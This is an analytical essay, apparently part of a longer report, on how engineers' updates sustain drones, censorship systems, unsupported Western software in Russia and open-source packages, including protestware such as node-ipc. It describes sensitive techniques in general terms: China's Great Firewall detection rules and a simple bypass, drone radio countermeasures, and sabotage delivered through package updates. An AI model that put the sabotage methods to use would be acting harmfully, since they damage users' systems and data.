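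Field studies from 2026 explain part of the disagreement, because they describe updates of very different sizes. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, written for the Australian Army Research Centre, draws on interviews with 38 people, including Ukrainian soldiers and drone makers and Australian officials. One participant said changes came every week. Molloy reports that long-range drones undergo a major modification every four to six weeks, with smaller changes in between. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), based partly on interviews in Ukraine, divides four years of aerial drone development into eight phases, which average six months each.

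Molloy's account of radio frequencies shows why the work doesn't end. In 2023 most small attack drones used two bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 their makers had spread them across about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and jamming units along the front could no longer cover the whole range. Many drones also switch frequencies in flight. Each change forces the other side to find the new signals and build or reprogram jammers, and when those jammers work, the drone makers have to change frequencies again.

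Engineers can also avoid this contest by replacing the drone's radio link with a cable. In March 2024 the Ukrainian radio expert Serhiy Beskrestnov identified Russian drones that sent video and received commands through a thin fibre-optic cable, which unwound behind them as they flew. These drones have no radio signal to jam, so they don't need new frequencies. Molloy writes that Ukraine fielded the same kind of drone a week later. One manufacturer told her that his company had built one in 2022, but that 500 metres of cable cost $1,000 then.

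The cable adds weight and catches on trees, and soldiers began defending themselves with nets and shotguns. But shotguns make the design obsolete much more slowly than a jammer that someone can retune overnight. A change in hardware can therefore keep a drone useful for longer without updates from its engineers, even in a war where drone software changes weekly.

### Retraining the guidance

Jamming has also encouraged the use of AI. A pilot selects a target on the screen, and if the radio link breaks, software on the drone tracks the target in the camera image and steers towards it. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026) cites a March 2025 estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. The strikes were still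 not very precise. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian start-up, sells a guidance module for $300.

A model that recognizes vehicles goes out of date when the vehicles change. Crews have welded cages onto their vehicles to stop drones, first over the turrets and later around the whole vehicle. Both armies also use inflatable and plywood decoys and cloaks that hide heat. Retraining the model requires footage of the new shapes, and people have to mark the real vehicles in it. The engineers then test the model on footage it hasn't seen and load the new weights onto the drones.

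In December 2024 Reuters reported that OCHI, a Ukrainian system that collects video from drone crews, had gathered two million hours of footage since 2022. Soldiers also have a reason to upload their recordings, because a government platform gives them points for strikes, such as 40 for a tank, which they can exchange for more drones, according to The Reset's *Drone Wars*. Western firms also get data by paying some units to fly the firms' drones in battle.

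It is harder to establish how often makers retrain their models on this footage, and they may do so less often than they change radios. A tank with a cage still has tracks and a gun, so a model may still recognize it. Software that only has to follow a target the pilot has chosen also needs less information about tanks than software that searches for its own targets. A fully autonomous drone would probably need retraining more often, because it would have to tell a working vehicle from a decoy or a burnt-out wreck without help.

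### Who makes the changes

The manufacturers of American weapons such as Excalibur make the changes, and Ukraine has to ask for them through the Pentagon. A US defence official said that fixes sometimes arrived within hours or days, but gave no examples. Ukrainian officials complained of bureaucracy.

Ukraine's own drones have many more people working on them, often close to the front. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes engineers embedded with military units who work with private companies to refine radio and fibre-optic controls, and volunteers who assemble drones in a workshop in Lviv. One soldier told Molloy that his unit had changed the antennas and signal boosters on a commercial drone so it could fly 15 kilometres out and back instead of 3. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, a product can go from prototype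 to the front within weeks.

Wiggins (2026) reports that Ukrainian engineers put electronics in the hollow core of the cable spool, while the Russians fill it with explosives. According to GIS Reports, Russia seems to develop ideas more slowly but then mass-produces the successful ones.

Ukraine's drone engineers are therefore enormously important as a group, but each has very little leverage. If all of them stopped work, Russian jammers might make many of the radio-controlled drones useless within weeks or months. If one company's staff refused, the army could turn to other firms. Molloy says more than 500 were making small attack drones in 2025, up from seven in 2022. A country fighting off an invasion also has less trouble finding willing engineers than Google had in 2018. The American manufacturers had more leverage over each weapon because Ukraine couldn't easily reprogram their shells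 and bombs itself.

### Why repression might need fewer updates

A government that uses similar technology against its own population usually faces opponents with much less engineering capacity than an enemy army. Protesters may include some excellent programmers, but they have no arms factories, they seldom get to take the police's equipment apart, and the police can arrest them.

The government also controls the ground, the network and the law. It can ban jammers, make phone companies register every SIM card, and send technicians to repair a broken camera the next morning, whereas Ukraine can't order Russia to stop jamming. Hong Kong's government banned masks after protesters wore them.

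Inaccuracy may also matter less. At a 6% hit rate, an army has to fire about 17 expensive shells for each success. A camera system that identifies only 6% of the people at a demonstration of 10,000 still gives the police 600 names, and the next search costs almost nothing. Someone who attends ten demonstrations, with an independent 6% chance of identification each time, has a

1 − 0.94^10 ≈ 46%

chance that the police identify them at least once. In practice the chances aren't independent, but many people would stay at home at much lower odds. Fear may not even require a working system. One passage in Molloy's study notes that the sound of a drone terrifies people whether or not it is armed.

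Inaccurate repression works only up to a point, because a threat keeps people away from protests only if staying away makes them safer. If a badly outdated system sends the police to people who stayed at home as often as to people who marched, it still frightens everyone but gives nobody a reason to stay at home. A government that wants obedience as well as fear needs its system to identify protesters better than chance, which requires far less accuracy than a drone needs to hit a bridge.

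### Censorship as the counter-case

Internet censorship fits this argument badly. Governments control the networks and can imprison people who evade their filters, yet censors and the developers of circumvention tools have been responding to each other's software for decades.

*How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic* (Wu, Sippe and colleagues, 2023) documents one move in this contest. Tools such as Shadowsocks encrypt a connection from its first byte, so that it looks like random data, with no pattern for the censor to recognize. In November 2021 China's national filter began to treat the lack of a pattern as suspicious. It examined the first data packet a user sent abroad and let it through if it resembled a common web protocol, began with six ordinary typed characters, or contained enough such characters elsewhere.

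The filter also checked the average number of ones per byte. In random data, about half of a byte's eight bits are ones, so the average is close to 4. A packet passed if its average was 3.4 or less, or 4.6 or more. If a packet met none of the conditions for passing, the filter could block the connection.

The researchers estimated that these rules would also catch about 0.6% of innocent traffic. The censors limited the damage by applying them only to certain foreign data centres and blocking only about a quarter of the connections that matched. That was still enough to make the tools miserable to use. Someone who opened ten connections had about a 95% chance of losing at least one, and each block also cut off the same service on that server for three minutes.

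Developers could get past the filter with a very small change, such as putting six typed characters at the start of each connection. According to Wu and colleagues, the developers' workarounds still worked in February 2023, fifteen months after the blocking began. So censorship needs updates, but in this case the censors left a known hole open for far longer than a drone radio lasts in Ukraine. They may have judged that closing it would block too much ordinary business, or that too few people were still getting through to matter.

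A government can also buy the updates. In September 2025 a leak of more than 500 gigabytes of files exposed the work of Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells filtering systems abroad. Its customers included Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar, and its staff studied circumvention apps to find traits the filter could recognize. A government with few such engineers could therefore keep up with new circumvention apps for as long as Geedge supported it. Amnesty International reported that Pakistan used technology from Sandvine, a Canadian company, before turning to Geedge in 2023.

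SpaceX, the American company that runs the satellite internet service Starlink, is better at engineering than Iran's censors. Starlink bypasses Iran's networks completely, and Iran made using it a crime in 2025. During a near-total internet shutdown in January 2026, Iran jammed Starlink connections, and security forces reportedly searched homes for the dishes. Starlink terminals normally use GPS to work out their position, so the kind of jamming that misled Excalibur can disrupt them. SpaceX can respond to jamming with new software, but software can't stop police from finding a dish when they search a roof.

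### When citizens have engineers too

Starlink shows that people under a repressive government don't need their own engineering base if somebody abroad will provide one. The US government has long helped pay for tools for getting around censorship, and exiles have hacked police systems from countries where those police can't arrest them. This support is fragile because a foreign government can cut its funding and a company can switch off its service.

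Repression can also turn into war. After Myanmar's army seized power in 2021 and shot protesters, some of its opponents took up arms and built drones from commercial parts. The army then needed jammers and drones of its own, as well as the cameras and filters it used in the cities. The Irregular Warfare Center's *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine Drone War* links to a study that calls Myanmar's war the world's second-biggest drone fight, and to another on drones among Mexican cartels. The rebels and the cartels both learned to use drones without a state's arms industry. A government may be wrong to expect its opponents to stay technically unskilled, because its violence can give them a reason to learn.

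### What sets the pace

An owner needs frequent updates when a system has to be precise, a skilled opponent is attacking it, and no cruder method would do the job. Excalibur met all three conditions when its target was a bridge or a single gun, and it became useless within months. When Ukraine could fire unguided rockets over a wide area instead, it no longer needed anyone to repair the guidance.

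At home, governments can often fall back on cruder methods when a system falls out of date. If a circumvention tool defeats their filter, they can block every foreign data centre or switch off the internet. If cameras fail to recognize people, police can check papers at the entrance to a square. But a shutdown also stops online payments and businesses, and checkpoints, like Hong Kong's mask ban, need thousands of officers. An up-to-date filter or recognition model lets a government avoid much of that expense, so engineers who refuse to update one can make repression more expensive even when they can't stop it.

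A government with a large, loyal police force and little foreign trade could manage for a long time with outdated software. One that depends on online commerce, or doubts that its officers would obey, has much more reason to keep its engineers happy.

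## Russian organizations that kept running Western software after 2022

The war in Ukraine also led to probably the largest real test of what happens when suppliers' engineers stop working for their customers. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Microsoft, SAP, Oracle, Cisco and many other Western technology companies withdrew from Russia. SAP, a German company whose software large businesses use for accounts, stock and payroll, had more than 1,000 customers there. Executives and governments made these decisions, not engineers, but the customers lost much of what they would have lost in an engineers' strike, including repairs, patches and new versions.

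### How the suppliers left

Western technology companies first suspended sales in Russia. SAP did so on 2 March 2022, according to InformationWeek's *SAP Exits Russia, Shuts Down Cloud*, and Microsoft followed two days later, as Interfax's *Microsoft suspends new sales in Russia* (2022) reported. Cisco, which makes network equipment, had already suspended sales, according to ITPro's *Microsoft suspends sales in Russia amid mass tech boycott*. By April the database company Oracle had withdrawn all its operations from Russia and Belarus, ITPro Today's *SAP Is Shutting Down Russian Data Centers, Leaving the Country* reported.

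Some Western vendors kept serving Russian customers into 2023. SAP announced in April 2022 that it would leave Russia, but it kept supporting customers who weren't under sanctions because ending their contracts early would have cost it penalties. It let those contracts expire at the end of 2023, according to BusinessLIVE's *SAP to terminate customer support in Russia by end of the year* (2023). Microsoft stopped renewing licences after 30 September 2023, but existing subscriptions stayed valid until they expired, BM.GE (2023) reported.

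Microsoft's Russian cloud customers kept their access for two years after it stopped sales in the country. In March 2024 the company warned them that after the 20th they would lose its cloud products and "any data stored in them", according to Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft suspends access to cloud services for Russian companies*. Disconnections began only on 16 May, in batches of five to ten customers, according to Interfax's *Microsoft starts rolling disconnection of its cloud products in Russia* (2024). Customers therefore had about ten weeks to move if they started at the warning, or 26 months if they started when sales stopped. Engineers who walked out would probably give the owner of a weapons or policing system much less notice.

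After the cut-off, cloud customers could not keep the programs running, because they ran on Microsoft's computers. Microsoft later used the same power against an Israeli intelligence unit. But many Russian companies had installed their software on their own machines, and SAP (2022) acknowledged in an April letter that these customers could carry on "independently of SAP". They could no longer get new licences or official updates, but their existing copies still worked.

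### How many kept using it

The best year-by-year record of continued use is for SAP software. SAPLAND, a Russian portal for SAP specialists, has surveyed people at companies that use it. *Исследование перспектив развития SAP систем в российских компаниях* (2025) gives the latest results, and a slide presentation by the portal's director, *Перспективы развития SAP в России* (Сковородин, 2025), gives earlier ones.

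| Company's plan for its SAP systems | May–June 2022 | Sept–Oct 2023 | Aug–Oct 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep using them (in 2025, all or most of them) | 60% | 46% | 58% |
| Keep some and replace others | not reported | 28% | 27% |
| Replace all of them | 18% | 12% | 11% |
| Undecided | 22% | 14% | 4% |

In 2025, 85% of respondents said their companies were keeping at least some SAP systems. The true share is probably lower. About three-quarters of the respondents were architects, consultants and developers who worked on SAP, and SAPLAND recruited them through its own mailing list and Telegram channel. People whose companies had already dropped SAP had less reason to follow either one.

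Most counts of other software come from people with the opposite interest. In August 2023, about a year and a half after sales stopped, Forbes Russia estimated that up to 90% of corporate clients still used Microsoft products, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft to cut off Russian companies from software updates* (2023). By January 2025, experts estimated that Russian products made up only about a quarter of companies' IT, according to Guide's *Импортозамещение — это не по любви, а по регуляторике* (2025). CNews' *Программное преклонение перед Западом* (2026) reports that a year later the Russian software company Naumen found more than 70% of companies still using foreign business software, though it asked only about 80 managers.

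CNews' *Треть крупного российского бизнеса продолжает использовать ПО бежавших из России зарубежных компаний* (2026) reports figures from a Russian centre that promotes domestic replacements for foreign software. The centre found that, four years after foreign vendors withdrew, at least 30% of large companies were running foreign software bought before 2022 without technical support or security updates. VMware, which lets one physical server do the work of several, was on about 80% of corporate servers before 2022 and was still on about 40% four years after the withdrawal.

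If VMware's share halved at a steady rate over four years, it lost about 16% of its remaining value each year, since

0.5^(1/4) ≈ 0.84.

At that pace, it would still be on a fifth of corporate servers in 2030. The companies that find it hardest to replace may take longer.

Each of these counts is imperfect, but people who sell replacements and people who make their living from SAP agree that a lot of Western software is still in use. The vendors might exaggerate the danger of the old software, but they have little to gain from admitting that few customers have switched.

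### Who does the engineers' work now

Most of these systems still have people working on them. In SAPLAND's 2025 survey, 86% of respondents said their companies were actively adding to or changing their SAP systems, and only 3% said they had frozen them. In 42% of cases the company's own staff did all the work, and in another 53% they shared it with contractors.

SAPLAND's *Исследование стратегий замещения / развития SAP-систем в российских компаниях* (2024) describes how Russian companies kept SAP software running, based on interviews with 27 heads of IT. The large companies employed their own developers, architects and support staff, who could adapt the software when the business or the law required it. These companies expected to use SAP for another seven to ten years. One had bought nearly everything on SAP's price list and, years after SAP stopped selling in Russia, planned to move more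 of its businesses onto the software. Its licences were a reserve it could still draw on, like the stock of parts that Honda lacked in 2010.

Smaller companies struggled to afford such a team. One had moved its personnel records to 1C, a Russian business system, because the law on such records changes often. This fits Lehman's law. A foreign-owned company had separated its copy of SAP from its parent's global system by October 2022. Its staff made no large changes to the software after that, but they still modified it.

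Other companies buy licences and components through unofficial importers for 30–100% more than the official price. Updates from these sellers are also risky. Igor Bederov, a Russian security specialist, said in Kommersant's *ПО старым ценам* that malicious code had already turned up in these channels.

Some organizations keep using the software without a valid licence. According to ServerNews' *Без техподдержки, апдейтов и прав*, about half of companies use Microsoft's mail software without renewing their licences or getting security updates. That figure is uncertain because it includes Microsoft 365, which depends partly on Microsoft's cloud, and because the article suggests that it reflects new sales better than software in use.

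Russian developers now make 80% of new sales in VMware's market, but many customers find their products inadequate. In Naumen's survey, 32% of companies had found no Russian program that could fully replace the foreign one, 16% thought Russian software was too expensive, and 12% were waiting for the foreign suppliers to return. It can also be hard to replace one program without disrupting others. Western backup software, for example, is closely integrated with VMware, Microsoft and Oracle products, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Still Relies on Western Backup Software Despite Push for Domestic IT* (2026).

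### The decree that moved its own deadline

On 30 March 2022 President Vladimir Putin signed a decree aimed at ending the use of foreign software in critical information infrastructure, which includes important computer systems in government, energy, transport, banking and defence. From the next day, state-linked organizations and natural monopolies needed approval to buy foreign software for these systems, and the decree banned them from using it there from 1 January 2025 (DLA Piper, 2022). The ban covered copies already installed, according to B1's *Law Messenger*.

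Most organizations missed the deadline. A month before it, estimates suggested that only 15–20% would meet it, according to www1.ru's *Russian State-Owned Companies Struggle to Comply with Presidential Decree* (2024). By the end of 2025, about 40–45% of organizations with critical infrastructure had switched to Russian software, according to an association of Russian software makers cited in CNews' *Критическая инфраструктура не успевает перейти на российское ПО* (2026).

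The government kept moving the date. In September 2025 it proposed 1 January 2028, with extensions to December 2030. The rules it published on 18 November 2026 are looser, as Interfax's *Правительство утвердило правила и сроки перехода значимых объектов КИИ на российское ПО* sets out:

- The two most important categories of system have until 1 September 2028 if suitable Russian software exists.
- Systems in those categories that depend on special projects to develop new software can have until 2031 or 2036.
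- The third category, about 92% of the total, has until 1 January 2036.

The last date is eleven years after the original deadline.

Some owners tried to escape the decree by understating the importance of their systems or splitting them into smaller ones, market participants told Interfax in *Минцифры предложило сроки перевода значимых объектов КИИ на российское ПО*. Owners also had a financial reason to delay, because approved equipment can cost hundreds of millions of roubles, while the digital ministry has proposed fines of up to 700,000 roubles for companies, according to Rambler's *Минцифры определилось со штрафами за непереход на российское ПО*. In June 2025 the minister said that subsidies for installing Russian software were unlikely, Interfax's *Subsidies for installing Russian software unlikely* (2025) reported.

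The 2036 deadline is therefore weak evidence of how fast Russia could replace the software in an emergency. An owner whose old system still works can wait for a better replacement or argue for another extension. If the same system had stopped working in 2022, the owner would have accepted a worse replacement and switched sooner.

### Security holes and the price of leaving

Unpatched mail servers are the clearest danger. Russia's technical security regulator warned that one flaw in Microsoft Exchange affected about 77,000 Russian servers. Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, says that Exchange was the target in half of the attacks on publicly reachable applications investigated in Russia in 2023. But Exchange was so common that it would have attracted many attacks even if every owner had installed every patch. Neither figure shows how many servers attackers got into because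 a patch was missing.

The centre that promotes Russian replacements argues that a planned migration is already cheaper than staying on unsupported software. Many owners evidently disagree, and SAPLAND's interviews suggest this is because large companies expected to lose functions they relied on and pay much more for IT if they switched. But some companies that stayed on SAP had trouble finding servers that could run it after Hewlett Packard left Russia.

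### The attack on Aeroflot

On the morning of 28 July 2025, Aeroflot, Russia's state-owned airline, reported "a failure in the IT infrastructure" and cancelled at least 49 flights, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Major cyberattack on Aeroflot causes chaos at Russian airports* (2025). Long queues formed at Sheremetyevo, the airline's main airport in Moscow. Prosecutors then confirmed that a cyberattack had caused the outage, according to AP News' *Cyberattack on Russian airline Aeroflot* (2025).

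Aeroflot cancelled 108 flights that day, nearly 42% of the total, according to Meduza's *Assessing Aeroflot's aftermath* (2025). The company said it had operated about 80% of its flights. The two percentages probably refer to different sets of flights, because 108 cancellations would be 42% of about 260 flights but 20% of 540. The Insider (2025) counted at least 114 cancellations, but its list extended into the evening of the next day.

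On the morning of 29 July the news agency Interfax counted 53 more cancelled flights. That afternoon Aeroflot said its schedule was back to normal. Experts estimated that the disruption had cost the airline 259 million roubles, or about $2.9 million.

Two groups claimed the attack: Silent Crow, whose members are unknown, and the Cyber Partisans, Belarusian hackers who oppose President Alexander Lukashenko. They said they had spent a year inside Aeroflot's systems, and Silent Crow claimed to have destroyed about 7,000 servers, according to Airways. An unnamed source told a Telegram channel that every system was down and that staff couldn't refuel the planes. Prosecutors confirmed that there was a cyberattack, but that doesn't establish any of these claims. Aeroflot's quick recovery suggests the damage was smaller than the hackers claimed, although an airline can fly for a while with backups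 and manual procedures.

The confirmed facts don't show that unsupported Western software let the hackers in, either. The hackers could have used a stolen password, which would have worked as well on a Russian system. But Aeroflot needed its technical staff to restore service, and an airline running its software without engineers might have been grounded much longer.

Aeroflot's estimated loss of 259 million roubles also helps explain why other companies put off replacing their software. Suppose that a company has a one-in-ten chance each year of an equally costly attack, and that migration would cost 500 million roubles and remove the risk completely (both the chance and the migration cost are invented). The company's expected loss is about 26 million roubles a year, so it would need about 19 years to recover the cost of migrating. The 259 million may leave out repairs and stolen data, and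 the risk would grow as attackers learned of more unpatched holes. Either would shorten the payback period, but a manager who expects to change jobs in three years would still have little reason to start.

### How long the software lasted without its suppliers

Cloud software stopped working as soon as the supplier disconnected it. Western software installed on its owners' own machines has run for years without its suppliers' engineers, though not always for as long as the 2022 headlines suggest. SAP supported most of its Russian customers until the end of 2023, so the 2025 survey shows that its software can run for nearly two years without SAP. Some of the companies in the 2026 count had probably gone longer without support, but their support ended at different times.

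The surveys also miss some failures. A company that replaced its Western system with a Russian one after a breakdown in 2023 would not appear in later counts of Western software in use. So the figures show that many systems lasted, but not how long a typical one would last.

Replacing Western software took, or was expected to take, from about a year to more than five. One foreign-owned company that had to leave SAP in 2022 moved to 1C in about a year. A large Russian company began replacing less important systems in 2022, started planning to replace its core SAP system in December 2023, and expected most of the work to take three years from late 2024. The state corporation that runs Russia's air traffic control had replaced Windows and VMware by July 2026, more than four years after Western vendors withdrew, according to CNews' *Госкорпорация, отвечающая за воздушное движение в России, мощно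 избавилась от софта Microsoft* (2026).

Many owners therefore had time to find a replacement, or to decide that they didn't need one. A similar refusal by a weapon's suppliers might work better, because jammers change their methods every three weeks to defeat a drone's radio. Accounting software also needs updates to keep up with tax law, but tax law changes less often and isn't changed to make the software fail. Police records and case-management systems are closer to business software, so a police force that runs them on its own servers could probably manage for years without the supplier.

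Software still needs somebody to maintain it after its vendor leaves, and Russia had plenty of programmers who already knew the Western products. A country with few such people would have struggled more. Even in Russia, a third of SAPLAND's respondents in 2025 reported a shortage of SAP specialists, more than for any other kind of IT worker. When SAP left, much of its engineers' leverage passed to these specialists. If they had also refused to work, many companies would have had nobody to update their payroll software the next time the law changed.

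## Open-source maintainers who used updates against states

When Western vendors left Russia, they stopped sending updates. Some people who write open-source software, which anyone may read, copy and change, have gone further by withdrawing code that other people's systems were still fetching, or by releasing updates meant to damage those systems. Developers call a package protestware when its maintainer, the person who publishes its new versions, changes or sabotages it in political protest. Unlike the Google petitioners, who could only threaten to stop working, a maintainer can sometimes affect a system that is already in use.

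### How a stranger's new version gets in

Most programmers build on packages, ready-made code that other people publish in a registry, such as npm for JavaScript or RubyGems for Ruby. Those packages build on other packages, so a program usually contains work by people its programmers have never heard of. *Alert* (2022), from Snyk, a company that looks for security flaws in code, gives the example of Vue.js, a popular toolkit for making web pages. Its command-line tool used a component that in turn used node-ipc, a package for passing messages between programs.

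That component accepted any version of node-ipc from 9.2.1 up to, but not including, 10, so that programmers could receive fixes without requesting each one. Whenever somebody newly installed the Vue tool, npm could pick the newest version in that range. When node-ipc's maintainer published 9.2.2, it therefore began reaching Vue's users without approval from anyone at Vue. Thieves also distribute code this way. In July 2026, attackers broke into the publishing process of another set of packages, and users received the bad versions through ordinary updates (Microsoft, 2026).

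A computer that never fetches the new version keeps running the old one. The maintainer can therefore influence a running system only while its owner keeps updating it or re-downloading the same code.

### The day Chef's software stopped

Chef, a Seattle company, made software that configures large numbers of servers. In September 2019 a former employee, Seth Vargo, learned from a tweet that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was a customer. Business Insider reported that the contract was worth $95,500 for a year. Vargo had written Chef Sugar, a popular add-on, and told Motherboard that he was having trouble sleeping because an agency that separated families was using his code. He publicly asked Chef to respond, waited 72 hours, and deleted his packages from RubyGems and GitHub, two sites where developers share code.

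A timeline by Chef (2019) records the first failures at 7:30 a.m. on 19 September. Servers that tried to download the missing packages could not finish configuring themselves, while those that already had copies kept working. Chef's engineers found the cause in a little over an hour. At 10:47 they began publishing renamed copies of the packages, and that evening they released modified versions of the software that depended on the missing code.

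Chef also asked RubyGems to restore the originals, arguing that Vargo had written them as an employee and that the company owned them. RubyGems agreed after seeing his employment agreement. The last package was back by 11:50 the next morning, about 28 hours after the first failure, although a status log by Chef (2019) lists the packages as restored more than two hours earlier.

The unattended life of Vargo's code was zero for a server that needed a fresh download. But the replacement time was only hours, because Chef had copies and the right to publish them. Chef would have had that right even if Vargo had owned the code, because its open-source licence lets anyone redistribute it. RubyGems' *chef-sugar 2.0.0* (2014), the package's page in the registry, lists new versions from November 2019 onwards and still names Vargo as the author.

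Vargo had much more success with the contract than with the code. On the day of the outage, Chef's chief executive, Barry Crist, told staff that the company would keep working with ICE. He called this a principled decision in *Chef's Position on Customer Engagement in the Public and Private Sectors* (Crist, 2019) and said it wasn't Chef's place to choose among government agencies according to their projects. Four days later he apologized and said Chef would not renew its contracts with ICE or its sister agency, Customs and Border Protection, and would give charities an amount equal to its 2019 revenue from the two agencies.

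Crist gave way three days after customers' service had been restored. The outage probably mattered because it turned a minor row on Twitter into a crisis for the company. Crist also thanked employees who had been arguing against the contracts for a year, and nobody can separate their influence from Vargo's. Chef promised to fulfil the existing contracts, which gave the agencies up to a year to find a replacement. ICE did not answer Motherboard's questions, and there is no public evidence that the outage affected any of its computers.

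### node-ipc

Brandon Nozaki Miller, who maintained node-ipc under the name RIAEvangelist, went further after Russia invaded Ukraine. On 7 March 2022 he published version 10.1.1, which looked up a computer's location and, if it was in Russia or Belarus, overwrote files with a heart emoji. The package's description did not mention the change. About ten hours later he published a nearly identical version, which Snyk suspects was meant to trigger automatic upgrades. He removed the destructive code in another release about five hours later, probably because someone had reported it on GitHub.

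A new major version, released on the evening of 8 March, left an anti-war message in a text file on users' desktops, and this time the release disclosed what it did. On 15 March Miller added the message to version 9.2.2, part of the older, more widely used branch that Vue depended on. Users of Unity, a tool for making video games, were surprised to find the file on their desktops too, and Unity released a corrected version the next day.

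The code that erased files was in only two versions of node-ipc, both in the 10.x branch, and they were available for less than a day. Programs that required a version below 10 could not receive it. Many reports that node-ipc erased files also gave its total downloads, about a million a week. If downloads are spread evenly, that is about 150,000 a day, but this figure covers all versions and countries and includes repeated downloads by the same machine. The number of Russian and Belarusian computers at risk must have been far smaller, though nobody has published a count.

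There is no reliable count of victims. A school student said the code had wiped a hard drive, according to ITPro's *Open source dev attacked for spreading data-wiping 'protestware'*. Someone claiming to work for an American human rights group said it had destroyed evidence of Russian war crimes on a server in Belarus. Gordon (2022) reports in *Russia’s largest bank tells its clients to delay downloading software updates* that the person later withdrew the post and that no organization has confirmed the story. Miller denied that the code had carried a destructive payload, according to SC Magazine, but Snyk reproduced the behaviour in a test.

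The official security notice rated the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Scanning software uses such notices to find affected versions and suggest safe ones. OSV's *Embedded Malicious Code in node-ipc* (2022) dates the notice to 16 March, eight days after Miller had removed the code. GitLab's *node-ipc behavior change* lists separate warnings for the versions that destroyed files and those that left a message. The notice came too late to protect anyone from the file-destroying versions, but only a day after the message reached Vue's users.

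No evidence has emerged that either government lost a file it needed. The code was also badly suited to attacking a military system, because it relied on an outside service to find the computer's location, and that lookup would have failed on an air-gapped network.

### Freezing, copying and checking

Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, advised its customers to stop updating software or to check the source code by hand before updating, though it did not report any damage from node-ipc. Russian researchers had begun to track projects that contained protests, according to Krebs on Security (2022).

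The quickest defence is pinning, which means naming an exact version of a package and refusing all others. Snyk told users to pin node-ipc to a version from before the protest. Pinning blocks hostile updates, but it also blocks security patches until someone changes the version number. It makes the owner independent of the maintainer immediately, but the owner becomes more exposed over time as people discover vulnerabilities in the pinned version.

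Private copies also protect against deletion, provided they are frozen. In the Chef outage, private mirrors that automatically copied RubyGems also had problems, because they followed the public registry. An owner who maintains a separate version of the code no longer needs the original maintainer, but has to employ engineers to write patches or carry them over one by one. As with SAP in Russia, the owner then depends on people it can hire more easily.

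Users can also wait before installing updates. Anyone who had accepted only releases at least a day old would have avoided both destructive versions of node-ipc. But a company that waits a week to install every release also gets security patches a week late, and attackers can compare the old and new code to find the hole that a patch closes. The company could install urgent patches immediately, but a hostile maintainer can label any release an urgent patch. Waiting also works best when other people install releases sooner, because somebody has to notice that a release is harmful.

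Checking updates by hand, as Sberbank suggested, is the most thorough defence, but it also takes the most work. If a program uses 500 packages, each package has one release a month, and a competent programmer needs half an hour to read the changes in each release, the reading takes 250 hours a month, or more than one and a half full-time jobs. Half an hour may be too low an estimate, because the altered node-ipc file was more than 1,000 lines long and Miller had disguised the words that would have revealed its purpose.

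The danger is still large enough to justify some of this. If each of those 500 packages had a one-in-10,000 chance per year of turning hostile, the chance of at least one doing so would be

1 − 0.9999^500 ≈ 4.9%.

Owners of weapons or policing systems have more reason to pay for checks on software updates than a company that makes web pages, and more money to spend on them. Maintainers therefore probably have the least leverage over the states they most want to stop. But an owner that stops updating its software to keep protesters out needs another way to keep out other attackers.

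### What researchers have studied since

Research on protestware has so far described it more than measured it. *Open Source Is Not One Thing* (2026) classifies it as an emerging kind of open source, in which an unpaid maintainer acts alone. Both traits affect the maintainer's leverage. A single person can publish a package, whereas Sharp thought isolated objectors were easy to deal with. No employer can threaten to stop an unpaid maintainer's wages. Snyk noted that Miller had more to lose in reputation because he maintained over 40 other packages.

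Fan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Developer Reactions to Protestware in Open Source Software*, analysed 684 posts about two cases. They found that discussion of protestware spread faster on GitHub than on social media, while news of ordinary security holes spread faster on social media. Some posts took sides and others explained how to repair the damage. This suggests that a protest first reaches other programmers, who can undo it, rather than the officials it is aimed at.

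*In War and Peace* (2022) asked how well protestware communicates a political message and whom it affects, and proposed surveying developers who depend on altered packages. Neither that paper nor the later work has shown that such a protest changed a government's conduct. Most protests don't try to break anything. In March 2022, the maintainers of styled-components, a package with about 4 million weekly downloads, added a message that appeared only on computers with Russian language settings (Checkmarx, *New Protestware Found Lurking in Highly Popular NPM Package*). ReversingLabs found a similar package that called for peace in Gaza.

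Some protest code has outlived the update that introduced it. In *Protestware in JavaScript UI Toolkits on npm Target Russian Language Sites*, Brown (2025) found two packages that contained a copy of a well-known library with a hidden script. On Russian and Belarusian websites, the script stops Russian-language visitors from clicking on anything and plays the Ukrainian anthem. A month later, Brown had found it in at least 28 more packages, in nearly 2,000 versions. Freezing software at a private copy is therefore useful only if that copy doesn't already contain protest code.

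In May 2026 node-ipc again carried malicious code, which stole passwords and other credentials and had no political purpose. The three bad versions came through an account with publishing rights, according to Corgea. Protest code and credential-stealing code both reach users as package updates. Each theft gives companies another reason to pin versions and delay updates, and those precautions also make future protests less effective.

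### The Linux maintainers

In October 2024, a state's law instead led to the removal of maintainers from Linux, an open-source operating system. Each part of its kernel, the core that controls the hardware, has maintainers. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior, removed 11 Russians from the official list, citing "various compliance requirements". He wrote that they could return if they supplied sufficient documentation (Saran, 2024, *Russian Linux kernel maintainers blocked*).

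The Record's *Linux creator approves de-listing of several kernel maintainers associated with Russia* reports that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said the change would stay and pointed to sanctions against Russia. It is unclear who made the decision. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that employs Kroah-Hartman, is based in the United States and has to obey American law, but The Insider noted that nobody had given concrete details of any legal demand. One of the 11 was back on the list within weeks.

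Those developers lost their say over parts of the kernel when they were removed as maintainers. Anyone in Russia can still download, change and run Linux. Russian users could suffer later if nobody else keeps up the code for hardware that only those developers cared about, but the users could fix their own copies.

A Linux maintainer would also find it much harder to do what Miller did, because other developers review changes to the kernel before users get them. Review lets users update without having to trust one person, but it requires a community of programmers that most small packages don't have.

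### The dispute over whether maintainers should do this

Vargo defended himself by appealing to personal responsibility. He thought many developers' code was "being used for evil without their knowledge", and that a person who finds out has to decide what to do. A programmer whose free library ends up in a drone is in the same position, and a rule that allows refusal only at build time would give that programmer no chance to refuse.

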